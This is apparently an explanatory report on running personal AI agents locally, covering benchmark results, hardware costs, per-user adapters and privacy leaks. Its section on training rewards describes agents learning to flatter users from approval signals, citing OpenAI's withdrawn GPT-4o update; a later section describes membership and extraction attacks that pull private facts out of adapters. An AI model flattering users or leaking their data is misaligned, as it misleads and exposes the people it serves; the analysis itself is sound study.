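Suppose an edit raises the success rate on calendar questions from 40% to 55%. OpenJarvis keeps the edit if the success rate on email tasks slips from 80% to 79.5%, but rejects it if that rate falls to 78%, even though the gain is much larger than the loss. This rule protects what already works, but it compares each edit with the current file rather than the original, so a long series of accepted edits could still lower a cluster's success rate by several percentage points.

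The search raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score over all eight benchmarks from 67.4% to 82.3%. Its score rose from 48.5% to 83.0% on programming problems and from 35.0% to 47.3% on GAIA, still well below Opus's 62.0%. Some edits trained the model, usually through an adapter, but most of the accepted edits on every benchmark changed something else. Changing all the parts together beat the best search confined to one part by almost 14 points on programming problems and by 3 on PinchBench.

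The laptop model's average of 82.3% is within about a point of Claude Opus 4.6's, but the comparison favours the laptop model. The researchers ran a separate search for each benchmark and reported the best result from three teachers, so the average describes eight specialised agents rather than the single general-purpose agent a person would want. They also tuned only the local models, and some of the same editing might have improved the cloud models' scores.

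The search also puts privacy at risk. To diagnose failures on a user's own tasks, the cloud model has to read some of that user's traces, which can contain text from mail or calendar entries. It may also have to supply the correct answers, because no one has written reference answers for tasks on private data. OpenJarvis removes names, passwords and other patterns before sending anything, leaves out sources marked as sensitive, and lets the user exclude more. But a trace about a letter from a clinic may still reveal a lot with the name removed. Users can keep all the data on their own hardware by choosing a larger local model as the teacher, but the main experiments did not test how well that works.

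### The headline figures

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the best local model, Qwen3.5-122B, came within 3.2 points of the best cloud model at about 1/800 of the cost per query. Qwen3.5-122B has 122 billion parameters and reached that score without the search.

| Benchmark (tasks) | What the agent does | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench (23) | Email, calendar and other chores | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
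| ToolCall-15 (15) | Picks the right tool and fills it in | 53.3% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| τ-Bench V2 (100) | Serves airline and shop customers | 89.5% | 91.6% | 77.1% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (40) | Guides phone customers through repairs | 89.4% | 86.2% | 75.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (100) | Solves programming problems | 93.9% | 78.6% | 48.5% |
| GAIA (50) | Answers questions in several steps | 62.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
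| LiveResearchBench (100) | Researches questions on the live web | 90.0% | 90.5% | 77.5% |
| DeepResearchBench (80) | Writes expert-level research reports | 90.1% | 80.5% | 75.8% |
| Average | | 83.5% | 80.3% | 67.4% |

The average gives every benchmark the same weight, so one of the 15 tasks in ToolCall-15 counts almost seven times as much as one of the 100 programming problems. The researchers warn that five runs provide little evidence about differences below 5 points, including the 3.2-point gap. They also had trouble connecting some tools to the cloud models. GPT 5.4 scored 33.3% on GAIA, below the 9-billion-parameter model, and a connection problem is a more likely explanation than weak reasoning.

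They also write that local models match or beat the cloud on four of the eight benchmarks, but no single local model does so on all four. PinchBench is a tie at 100%, because the test is too easy to separate the models. The lead over the best cloud model is less than one percentage point on τ-Bench V2 and one or two tasks out of 15 on ToolCall-15. The largest lead in number of tasks is on LiveCodeBench, where Google's Gemma4-26B solved 99.1% of the problems and Opus 93.9%. Those problems date from early 2025, a year before Gemma 4 came out, so the model may well have been trained on some of them.

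None of the eight benchmarks includes a conflict between the user's interests and a seller's, and in the two customer-service benchmarks the agent works for the company. A high score is therefore not evidence that an agent is loyal to the user.

### What the hardware costs

Qwen3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 10 billion of 122 billion. This makes it fast for its size, but all the parameters must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. The researchers ran it at 8 bits per parameter, which takes 122 GB for the weights alone. At 4 bits, the weights would still take 61 GB. An everyday PC has 16 GB of memory, according to Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?*.

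The next table combines the researchers' prices from April 2026 with their speed measurements. The times are for a long query, with about 32,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output.

| Hardware | Memory | Price | Model | Average score | Time for a long query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Mini M4 | 24 GB | $999 | Qwen3.5-9B | 67.4% | 9 minutes |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT (graphics card only) | 16 GB | $599 | Qwen3.5-9B | 67.4% | 1.4 minutes |
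| Arc Pro B70 (graphics card only) | 32 GB | $949 | Qwen3.5-27B | 73.5% | 4.3 minutes |
| Mac Studio M4 Max | 128 GB | $3,499 | Qwen3.5-122B | 80.3% | 1.6 minutes |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | $4,699 | Qwen3.5-122B | 80.3% | 3.4 minutes |

Prices have not come down since. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia says 'local AI is here'* reports that the DGX Spark, which Nvidia launched at $3,999, still cost $4,699 in September. In November, 32 GB of ordinary memory cost $434, which Engadget compares to almost two years of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription.

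None of this appears in the 800-fold saving, which compares only the fees that users pay for each query. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.009 per query on average, and the local model about a thousandth of a cent. But someone has to buy the machine. A DGX Spark that answers 100 queries a day for three years costs

$4,699 ÷ (100 × 365 × 3) ≈ $0.043 per query

This is almost five times the cloud fee. To break even within three years, the owner would have to send the machine about 480 queries every day. A long query also uses 23,169 joules (6.4 watt-hours) of electricity. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds only about a tenth of a cent, but it is roughly a hundred times the marginal cost in the headline comparison.

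Running an agent locally makes more financial sense for people who already own a suitable computer or who run an agent all day. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that heavy users pay thousands of dollars a year for cloud agents, and for them a $4,699 machine could pay for itself in two or three years. For everyone else, privacy and control are better reasons to buy one than saving money.

The researchers also found that local agents finished whole tasks about four times faster. The speedup depends heavily on the machine, as the nine minutes on the Mac Mini show, and the cloud can start answering a single question sooner.

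### The gap at the end of 2026

Both local and cloud models have advanced since May. Alibaba has released the local model Qwen3.8-27B. A version compressed to 1 bit per parameter fits easily in 16 GB of memory, though with mixed results, according to Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating* (2026). Cloud models have advanced further, and by the end of May several were stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February 2026.

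How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on which models are counted. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December, using a scale designed to track progress over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had reached a level that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had found an average lag of four months.

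Hardly anyone can run the largest of these models at home. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, take up about 1.4 TB, more than ten times the memory of a DGX Spark. Personal agents therefore mostly have to use smaller models, which lag further behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the true lag might be longer, since developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks.

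Figures from 2026 fit that range. In May, Epoch AI gave the hosted version of Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 a score of 144.9 on its index. OpenAI's o3, released ten months before the Qwen model, scored 147.3. The margin of error on the Qwen score runs from 141 to 151, so the lag could easily be a few months shorter or longer. On a different index in April, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 42, the same as the then eight-month-old GPT-5 on its medium setting. The leading cloud models scored 57.

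By September the gap looked larger. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. In that report, the best open model that fits on one graphics processor scored 40, which was 23 points below the top score. An open model that needs a whole server was 10 points below the top. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, so Mozilla has no obvious reason to exaggerate this gap.

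Public benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, changed its index so that 60% of it rests on private questions or hidden answers. With that change, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Developers of open models may have tuned them to questions they could see. But the company also replaced several tests, and IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* notes that the new version gives much more weight to long practical tasks. The open models may be worse at those tasks.

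A reasonable estimate is therefore that local models on a good home computer are six to twelve months behind cloud models, and the upper half of that range seems more likely. An 8-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB laptop will be further behind.

### Long and difficult tasks

The gap between local and cloud models hardly matters for short questions. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), a retrospective by Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports that local models can answer 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries. The gap is also small for simple chores, and the 9-billion-parameter model trailed Opus by only 3 points on PinchBench. It trailed by 14 points on research reports, 27 on GAIA and 45 on programming problems.

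The largest open models show the same weakness at a higher level. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on a set of very hard exam questions, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 34% on scientific research tasks in a terminal, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet it led every other model on a general test of terminal work, so difficulty alone does not predict where an open model will fall behind. Open models also lag by six to seven months in computer security, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

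A lag in months can be turned into a length of task. METR, a research nonprofit, scores models by the longest task, measured in human working time, that they complete half the time. By Mozilla's calculation this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and the best open models are 4.4 months behind:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.7

If the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about seven hours. Mozilla's technology chief makes the same comparison in *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois*. A model on a home computer, ten months behind the best closed model, would manage about three and a half hours. This is an extrapolation, and probably a generous one, because small models do worse on long tasks than their general scores suggest. These figures also assume a 50% success rate, which is too low for a personal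 agent that books flights, so the tasks a user can safely hand over are much shorter.

*What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (Lasn, 2026) reports one developer's tests of three sizes of Gemma 4 on a MacBook, scored on up to 138 checks with the answers written beforehand. Even the smallest model made all 14 tool calls correctly and extracted all 40 facts from a set of sentences. But it got 5 of 12 arithmetic and logic questions wrong, and it passed three of six checks that required it to work in a loop, using the result of one action to choose the next. Letting it write private notes before answering raised the loop score to five of six. The same setting reduced the largest model's programming score from ten working functions out of ten to five, and increased the time it took from 51 seconds to 14 minutes. The samples are small, but they suggest that users need to test such settings for each kind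 of task.

Small models do most of the steps in booking the wedding flight well, such as finding the invitation, reading the date and filling in a search form. The risky steps are adding baggage fees to 30 fares and checking that a connection leaves enough time. A well-designed harness would use ordinary code for those, and OpenJarvis includes a calculator and a code interpreter that run on the user's machine. The agent could also send a hard step to a cloud model, but the data for that step would leave the machine too. Bargaining with a seller's agent is harder to split into easy and hard steps, because the other side may be using a stronger model at every turn.

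## Training a model on one person's data

A model small enough to run at home might make up for some of its weakness by knowing its user well. Three common ways to give it that knowledge are a written profile, retrieval memory and a personal adapter. The harness adds the profile to every input. With retrieval memory, it adds only the records relevant to the current request. A personal adapter is trained on the user's records, so the model doesn't need them in its input. For the wedding flight, a profile might contain the line "prefers direct flights", retrieval might fetch four old bookings, and an adapter would carry the combined effect of all of them.

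### What an adapter changes

Most of a language model consists of large matrices, grids of numbers that the computer multiplies with the numbers representing the text. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual method for making an adapter, leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

Many of the matrices in Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full training would change all 16.8 million values in each. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the adapter needs only

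4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 new values

This is 0.4% as many. A reduces the input to eight numbers, and B turns them into a correction to the output. B usually starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect.

Adapting two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers adds 4.19 million values, or about 8 MB. Training an adapter also needs far less memory than full training. Full training with Adam, a standard algorithm, takes about 12 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and two running averages, or 84 GB for this model. An adapter needs gradients and averages only for the new values, so most of the memory goes to the frozen model, which takes 3.5 GB at 4 bits, and to the intermediate results of the calculation.

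An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. A user who replaces Qwen3.8-27B with its successor has to train a new adapter, whereas a written profile works with any model.

### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, gave each user a private adapter. They call the method OPPU, for One PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) Per User. They tested it on LaMP, a benchmark in which a model must predict what a particular person would choose or write. The tasks include tagging a film the way that person would, guessing how many stars they gave a product, and writing a headline in their style.

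They first trained Llama-2-7B on each task with other people's data, so that it could do the task but had learned nothing about the test users. Then they froze the model and, for each of the 100 users with the longest histories, trained a separate adapter on that user's history. If the history consisted of pairs, such as a review and its rating, the adapter learned to produce the second part from the first. If it was plain text, such as tweets, the adapter learned to predict the next token.

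| Task and measure | No personal data | Four retrieved records | Adapter | Adapter and four records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, accuracy | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| News categories, accuracy | 78.7% | 83.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Citations, accuracy | 65.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Product ratings, average error in stars (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Paper titles, word overlap | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
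| Tweets, word overlap | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |
| Headlines, word overlap | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |

Adding an adapter to retrieval improved all seven scores, by an average of about 2.5% according to Tan and colleagues. The adapter alone did worse than four retrieved records on five of the seven tasks. Some of the tests are small. There were only 112 product ratings, so the drop in average error from 0.223 to 0.179 stars amounts to about five stars in total.

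Written profiles gave inconsistent results. A summary of the user's history raised accuracy on citations to 75.6%, higher than with retrieval or the adapter, but increased the error on product ratings to 0.321 stars.

The adapter did best when the user's history held nothing similar to the question. In one test, the researchers kept only each user's 100 least relevant records. On citations, accuracy with one retrieved record fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, worse than with no personal data, while the adapter stayed at 68.3%. An irrelevant record in the input can mislead the model, but an adapter may have learned general preferences that still apply. On tweets, however, even retrieving an irrelevant record worked better than the adapter.

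### Adapters against retrieval

Salemi and Zamani (2024) found much less benefit from adapters in a larger study, *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They trained 37,560 adapters for FlanT5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. Adapters improved on the unpersonalized model by 1.07% on average, retrieval by 14.92%, and the two together by 15.98%. On film tags, the smallest adapters raised accuracy from 35.9% to 36.0%, whereas OPPU had gained 12 points.

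The amount of data can't explain this difference, because users in the film task had more records on average than OPPU's users (87 against 56). The reason is probably that Tan and colleagues had already trained their model on the task, so each adapter only had to learn what was particular to one user. Salemi and Zamani trained their adapters on top of a general-purpose model. Someone training an adapter at home would also start with a general-purpose model, though today's start out far better at most tasks than FlanT5 did.

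Two studies from 2026 suggest that whether adapters work better than retrieval depends on what the model has to know. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reran OPPU on six LaMP tasks, which mostly test habits, and OPPU beat retrieval on all but news categories. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on questions about long conversations. On the PersonaMem benchmark, adapters scored 44.3% and retrieval 44.5% overall. Retrieval was better at recalling facts the user had mentioned (52.7% against 33.6%), while adapters were better at explaining why the user's preferences had changed (74.7% against 64.9%). On LoCoMo, which mainly asks for details from conversations, retrieval scored 51.4% and adapters 33.1%.

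It makes sense to keep facts in notes the agent can retrieve and to use an adapter, if there is one, for habits. For example, a wedding date belongs in the notes, while an adapter could learn that the user tends to pay extra for direct flights.

Giving the model the whole history beat both methods, scoring 53.3% on PersonaMem and 71.1% on LoCoMo, but long inputs are slow to process and take up memory. *ProTTT* (2026) describes a method that stores a user's history in parameters instead. Processing one user's history took 2.82 seconds. After that, the average input shrank from 18,900 tokens to 748 and the model answered ten times faster, which would matter even more on a laptop.

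An agent can also shorten the input by condensing old records into summaries, but this works badly with small models. *LUNAR* (2026) tested 19 models on records of user behaviour and found that retrieving the original snippets beat compressed memory in every case. Small models, including one with 8 billion parameters, lost the most. Someone running an agent on a laptop should therefore keep the original records searchable.

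### How much data one person supplies

In Salemi and Zamani's tests, the average LaMP user has between 16 and 205 records, depending on the task, while OPPU's most active users averaged between 56 and 960. In the film-tagging task, a user's whole history is about 5,300 tokens, so an adapter with 4.19 million values has roughly 800 values for every token it learns from. An adapter that large can easily fit each past example exactly and still predict the next one badly, which is called overfitting.

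Salemi and Zamani found that in five of seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help users who had more records. Writing paper titles was one of the two exceptions. In 17 of the 18 cases where an adapter made the titles worse, the user was not the main author of most of the papers in their profile, so the adapter had probably learned their co-authors' style. A mailbox poses the same problem on a larger scale, because other people wrote most of the text in it.

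Training on narrow data can also make a model worse at things it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. After Das and colleagues trained an adapter on PersonaMem, the model's scores fell slightly, from 92.3% to 90.7% on school mathematics problems and from 68.5% to 67.4% on a test of general knowledge.

An adapter also goes out of date. If a user has a baby and stops taking 6 a.m. flights, an adapter trained on years of old bookings still favours early departures. *SPRInG* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for ignoring such changes. Its method finds the new interactions that the current adapter predicts poorly and prioritizes them in further training.

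Other people's data can make up for a user's short history. Sui and colleagues compared adapters and found that much of what each one learns is common to many users. In their tests, 32 directions of change from one group's adapters, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of the changes in other people's adapters. Their system, LINEUP, learns the common part once from many users and then trains only eight numbers for each new user. It outscored OPPU on all six tasks. With one record per user, it scored 80.6% on news categories, compared with 79.3% for OPPU and 78.3% with no personalization.

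Sui and colleagues emphasize how much storage this saves a company with many users, but one person at home can easily store 8 MB. That person benefits instead from needing fewer records. However, they also depend on whoever collected the other people's histories and trained the common part, much as they already depend on Alibaba for the model.

### Second Me and OpenClaw-RL

LaMP adapters each learn a single task, but the company Mindverse has tried to model a whole person. *AI-native Memory* (2024), an early paper behind the project, proposed training a neural network to hold all of a user's memories. It reported that in first experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA seemed large enough for one user.

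Mindverse's *Second Me*, released in 2025, is open-source software that people can install on their own computers. The user uploads notes and documents. A language model extracts the people and topics in them and writes training examples from this material, and the software trains a small model on those examples. The small model learns to answer questions about the user, add missing personal context to the user's requests to other AI systems, and criticize the answers. Other language models graded how well it did these tasks, which is weaker evidence than a test against what real users later did.

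The training runs on the user's machine, and a Mac with Apple's own chips can handle larger models. Mindverse warns that models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters may be too weak for complex tasks. The extraction step also needs a capable model. If extraction fails, Mindverse suggests switching to a stronger model, for example through OpenAI's API. Using that API sends the user's documents to OpenAI before the local training begins.

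Second Me learns from a stock of documents, while the system in *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) learns as someone uses the agent. It applies reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it led to a good score, and takes the score from whatever happens next. Suppose the agent proposes a 6 a.m. flight and the user replies, "No, nothing before eight." The system extracts two signals from this reply: an evaluation (the proposal was bad) and a direction (search for later departures). A repeated question or a failed tool call can also supply signals.

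The agent is on a personal device, but a separate server extracts the training signals so that the user doesn't have to wait for training. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the training loop as cloud-hosted. In that setup, the user's corrections leave the device, and whoever runs the server produces the next version of the model. The code is public, so someone with enough hardware could in principle run the server at home.

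Phones can now train adapters, at least for small models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call LoRA training across different kinds of phones "now practical". A model with 1 billion parameters takes only 0.5 GB at 4 bits, which leaves most phones room for training. A 7-billion-parameter model takes 3.5 GB before counting any intermediate results, a tight fit on a phone with 8 GB. *From Volume to Value* (2026) avoids the problem with a compact retrieval memory on the device, which can update continually without changing any weights.

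### What the training rewards

An adapter like OPPU's learns to imitate the user. Training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to what the user did. Over many examples, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the user made each choice. If a user forgot to add a suitcase in six of their last ten bookings, and paid more at the airport each time, a well-trained adapter gives "no suitcase" a probability of 60%. An agent that always takes the most likely option will then leave out the suitcase every time. Retrieved bookings can lead an agent to the same mistake, but the user can see them and add a note.

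Training on approval has a different weakness. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) includes experiments with a reward model, a model that scores answers, which the researchers trained on pairs of answers where the user had preferred one to the other. For each pair, training minimizes

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. If a user prefers the answer that agrees with them in 70% of otherwise similar pairs, the best fit gives agreement a bonus of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer was true or useful. An agent trained to maximize this score therefore learns to flatter, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy.

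In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered its users. The company traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also said that stored memories of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they did so in general.

Training the agent at home removes one motive for flattery. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Combodied Agents* that personalized agents may optimize for engagement over wellbeing, and nobody earns money from engagement with a fully local agent. But the training formula is the same on any machine, so a local agent can still learn to flatter. Learning from live use adds another problem, because users can only correct what they notice. If the agent returns a $450 ticket and the user, unaware of a $410 one, replies "perfect, thanks", the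 system rewards the wrong choice. Failed tool calls are a more trustworthy signal, since a payment that didn't go through has failed even if the user sounds pleased.

An agent might flatter less if it had an accurate picture of the person rather than just a record of what pleased them. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) argues that having such a picture is different from remembering facts about someone. He took 14 autobiographies, from Saint Augustine's to that of the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša, and split each in half. Software used the first half to write a profile of about 7,000 tokens on how the author tends to reason and react. A language model then had to predict what the author did in situations from the second half. Five AI judges scored its answers from 1 to 5 against the real text, so agreeing with someone did not in itself raise the score.

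For the nine authors the model had the least information about, the profile raised the average score by 0.68 points. The first half of the book raised it by 0.91 but was about 25 times as long. The profile could make answers to factual questions worse. This fits the results of Das and colleagues, whose adapter was also better at explaining preferences than at recalling facts, and supports the view that the two abilities are distinct.

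The size of the gain is less certain. Across all 14 authors, the right profile added 0.35 points, but another author's profile, chosen at random, added 0.15. The scale also favours confident guessing, because a refusal scores 1 and a wrong prediction scores 2. In one set-up, the share of hedged answers fell from 41.2% to 0.4% when the model received the profile. That helps the score, but a flight agent should ask the user when it is unsure. Gulaya also developed the software that writes the profiles. Given an accurate profile of someone who forgets suitcases, a model will predict that they forget the next one, because predicting people correctly is still a form of imitation.

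### Getting facts out of an adapter

An adapter can memorize passages from its training data. Salemi and Zamani trained each adapter for 50 passes over its user's records, and repetition makes memorization more likely. Tan and colleagues warn that a personalized model might reveal private details.

Someone who obtains the adapter can look for such details in two ways. In a membership test, they take a sentence they suspect was in the training data and measure the probability the model assigns to it. This is particularly easy with an open-weight model, because they can run it with and without the adapter. If "my ear operation is on Tuesday" becomes a million times more probable with the adapter, the user's records very likely contained it or something close to it. In an extraction attack, they enter an opening such as "My operation is on" many times and look for continuations that recur, so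 they don't need to suspect a particular sentence beforehand.

Salemi and Zamani regard one adapter per user as private because no other user has access to it. That holds only while the file stays with its owner and nobody else can query the model, but a personal agent writes to shops and strangers. For those messages, the harness can leave a letter from a clinic out of the input, but to withhold a single fact stored in an adapter it has to switch off the whole adapter. With an adapter trained on old bookings, the agent might also reveal hints to a seller's agent about how much the user is willing to pay.

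Differential privacy limits this kind of leak mathematically. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small allowance for exceptions. The standard method caps the influence of each record on a training step and adds random noise. With n records, d trained values and a noise setting s, the length of the noise relative to the largest possible signal is

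s × √d ÷ n

With s = 1, which gives fairly weak protection even for a single step, an adapter with 4.19 million values and 200 records has a ratio of 2,048 ÷ 200, so the noise is about ten times as large as the signal. With a million records, the noise would be 0.2% of the signal. This comparison exaggerates the damage, since most random changes to an adapter barely affect its output, but it shows why a method that works for a company's pooled data suits one person badly. Training fewer values helps a great deal. For the eight numbers that LINEUP trains per user, the noise with 200 records would be 1.4% of the largest signal.

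The differential privacy guarantee covers each record separately. If ten messages mention the same operation, the bound for all ten together is e^(10ε), which may give no protection. The method also cannot hide the user's data as a whole, because an adapter must depend substantially on that data to be personal.

Deleting a fact is also harder from an adapter than from a notes file, where the user can remove a line and check that it has gone. Training spreads the effect of one record over millions of values that also encode everything else the adapter has learned. The reliable remedy is to train a new adapter without the record. This is practical for one person, but the user must have kept all the other records, and must delete old copies of the adapter and any training examples derived from the unwanted record. With Second Me, those examples include artificial questions and answers about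 the operation that the user may never have seen. Training the existing adapter further until it stops giving the answer is quicker, but the fact may still come out when someone words the question differently.

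## Where personal data goes when the model is local

A clinic's letter that is kept out of an adapter can still reach the internet. Even a fully local agent has to contact other people's computers to book the flight to Maria's wedding, and each contact reveals some information to someone else. Data can leave the user's machine by six routes.

| Route | What leaves | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
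| Web searches | Search terms and the names of the sites the agent visits | The search company, the sites and, in part, the internet provider |
| Tool servers | The content of each request, such as dates and a destination | The company behind the tool |
| Messages | Whatever the agent writes | The person or shop it writes to |
| Backups | Copies of notes, logs and adapters | The storage company, if the copies go to the cloud |
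| Telemetry | Usage statistics and crash reports, sometimes with fragments of text | The software's developers |
| Cloud steps | Any step the local model hands over, with the text needed to do it | The company that runs the cloud model |

Telemetry and backups are easy to overlook because they run in the background. A firewall that lists outgoing connections will reveal them, and users can usually switch them off. But the agent needs searches and tool calls for tasks such as finding a fare.

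Encryption hides the pages an agent reads, but an internet provider can usually still see which sites it contacts and when, which can reveal what the user asked. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) reports that research agents visit 70 to 140 domains for a single question. The researchers showed a language model examples of such visits paired with the questions behind them, then had it guess new questions from the visits alone. By their own measure, the guesses recovered over 73% of what the questions were about. From several sessions, the researchers could also infer up to 19 of 32 traits of invented users, such as gender and political views. The attack still worked when the observer missed 40% of the visits, and the defences they tried weakened it by only 29% on average.

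Running the agent at home makes this leak worse. When Muse does the research, the user's internet provider sees only a connection to Meta, but a local agent contacts every site from the user's own address. Jeong and colleagues assumed that the user had no VPN, a service that routes traffic through another company's servers. A VPN would hide the visits from the internet provider but reveal them to the VPN company. A simple fare search reveals little because it involves few sites. But if the agent looks up how soon a person can fly after an ear operation, it may visit clinics and patient forums, and the list of sites then reveals nearly as much as the letter.

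### Puda and the choice of how much to release

A user can't stop all of these flows, but can decide how much detail they carry. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this, built at the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank and several partner organisations. Puda, short for Private User Dataset Agent, collects a user's data across services and releases it to outside agents at a level of detail the user picks.

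It gathers the data in the browser, because most online services pass through there. The user therefore doesn't have to request records from each company under portability rights. An extension saves the address, title and HTML text of every page the user visits and sends them to a server, which the design places under the user's control. There, Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, writes a summary of each page and extracts keywords, each with a score and a label for the user's sentiment. Puda then combines the pages into three versions of the same history:

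- Detailed browsing history lists the addresses, titles and summaries of the pages.
- Extracted keywords leave out the pages but can still contain a place name or a medical condition.
- Predefined categories are entries that a language model picks from a fixed list with 26 broad headings, 256 narrower ones and 810 narrower still.

If the user has read a clinic's page about ear operations, the history names the clinic and the keywords may name the operation. The categories can contain only headings from a fixed list that includes no names or addresses, so the model cannot release either this way, even by mistake. Maeda and colleagues chose a fixed list because, they argue, an agent deciding for itself what is private will sometimes decide wrongly.

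Some entries on the fixed list are still sensitive, because it is based on Google's content categories, which include cancer. A combination of harmless entries can also identify someone. There are about 3 × 10²² ways to choose ten entries from a list of 810, far more than there are people. Most of those combinations never occur, but a company that received the same unusual list twice could probably guess that both came from the same person.

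In a test of the levels, eight Japanese participants played 20 fictional people, such as an 18-year-old K-pop fan from Chiba. Each fictional person had three browsing tasks of about 30 minutes, which produced histories of 50 to 110 pages. A travel-planning agent then received a budget, a trip length and one version of the data, and proposed three destinations with reasons. A language model graded each plan from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the person's preferences, whether it offered anything new and whether its reasons were valid. The last column of the table is calculated from the average grades.

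| Data the travel agent received | Average grade | Share of the full-history grade | Share of the gain over no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 53% | 0% |
| Profile only | 3.30 | 76% | 50% |
| Profile and 26 broad categories | 3.73 | 86% | 71% |
| Profile and 256 narrower categories | 3.96 | 92% | 82% |
| Profile and 810 narrowest categories | 4.20 | 97.2% | 94% |
| Profile and keywords (best setting) | 4.27 | 99% | 98% |
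| Profile and full history | 4.32 | 100% | 100% |

An agent that knows nothing about the person already scores 53% on the measure behind the 97.2% that Maeda and colleagues emphasise. The travel agent received a profile with the person's name, address, date of birth, age and gender at every level except "none", and these five facts account for half of the total gain. The narrowest categories keep 88% of what the browsing data adds beyond the profile. That is still a good result, but a user who chose this "private" level would have revealed their identity to the travel agent.

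The grades are also less reliable than they look. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cloud model from Google, both planned the trips and graded them. When grading, it had the full browsing history, so it may have favoured plans that used details found only in that history. Its grades correlated moderately (0.45 to 0.53) with the average grades of eight human graders, though individual graders did not agree closely with each other either.

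The researchers designed the access control that would hold an outside agent to the chosen level but did not build it. They also used a cloud model instead of a local one to pick the categories. That model, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, read the detailed history and keywords, so the test system sent OpenAI the most revealing data to produce the least revealing version. Maeda and colleagues acknowledge this and treat GPT-5 nano as a stand-in for future small models. Qwen3.8-27B could probably do this on a home computer now, though they did not test it.

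Categories suit a task like choosing a holiday, which depends on general tastes. Booking a flight to a wedding requires specific facts such as the date, which a list of interests doesn't contain. A local agent can keep such facts on the user's device until it fills in the booking form, and use something like Puda's levels to limit what it shares with shops and travel sites that only need data for recommendations.

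### Asking before each step

Puda's user chooses a level in advance, while the user of Perplexity's Portable Computer decides during the task. Perplexity released the program in August 2026 for Linux machines with at least 24 GB of graphics memory. It includes a 27-billion-parameter model, the harness, the connectors and a sandbox (an isolated area for running code). Every task starts on the user's machine. If the local model reaches a step it can't do reliably, the program asks the user for permission to send that step to a stronger cloud model.

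*Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer* (Nuñez, 2026) describes two demonstrations. In one, the agent read a folder of tax and investment documents and found unnecessary fees without using the cloud. In the other, it analysed a start-up's user data locally and posted the analysis to a Slack channel. The raw file stayed on the machine, but Slack received the conclusions, which are often the sensitive part. The program also connects to Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub, so much of what it reads is already on a company's servers.

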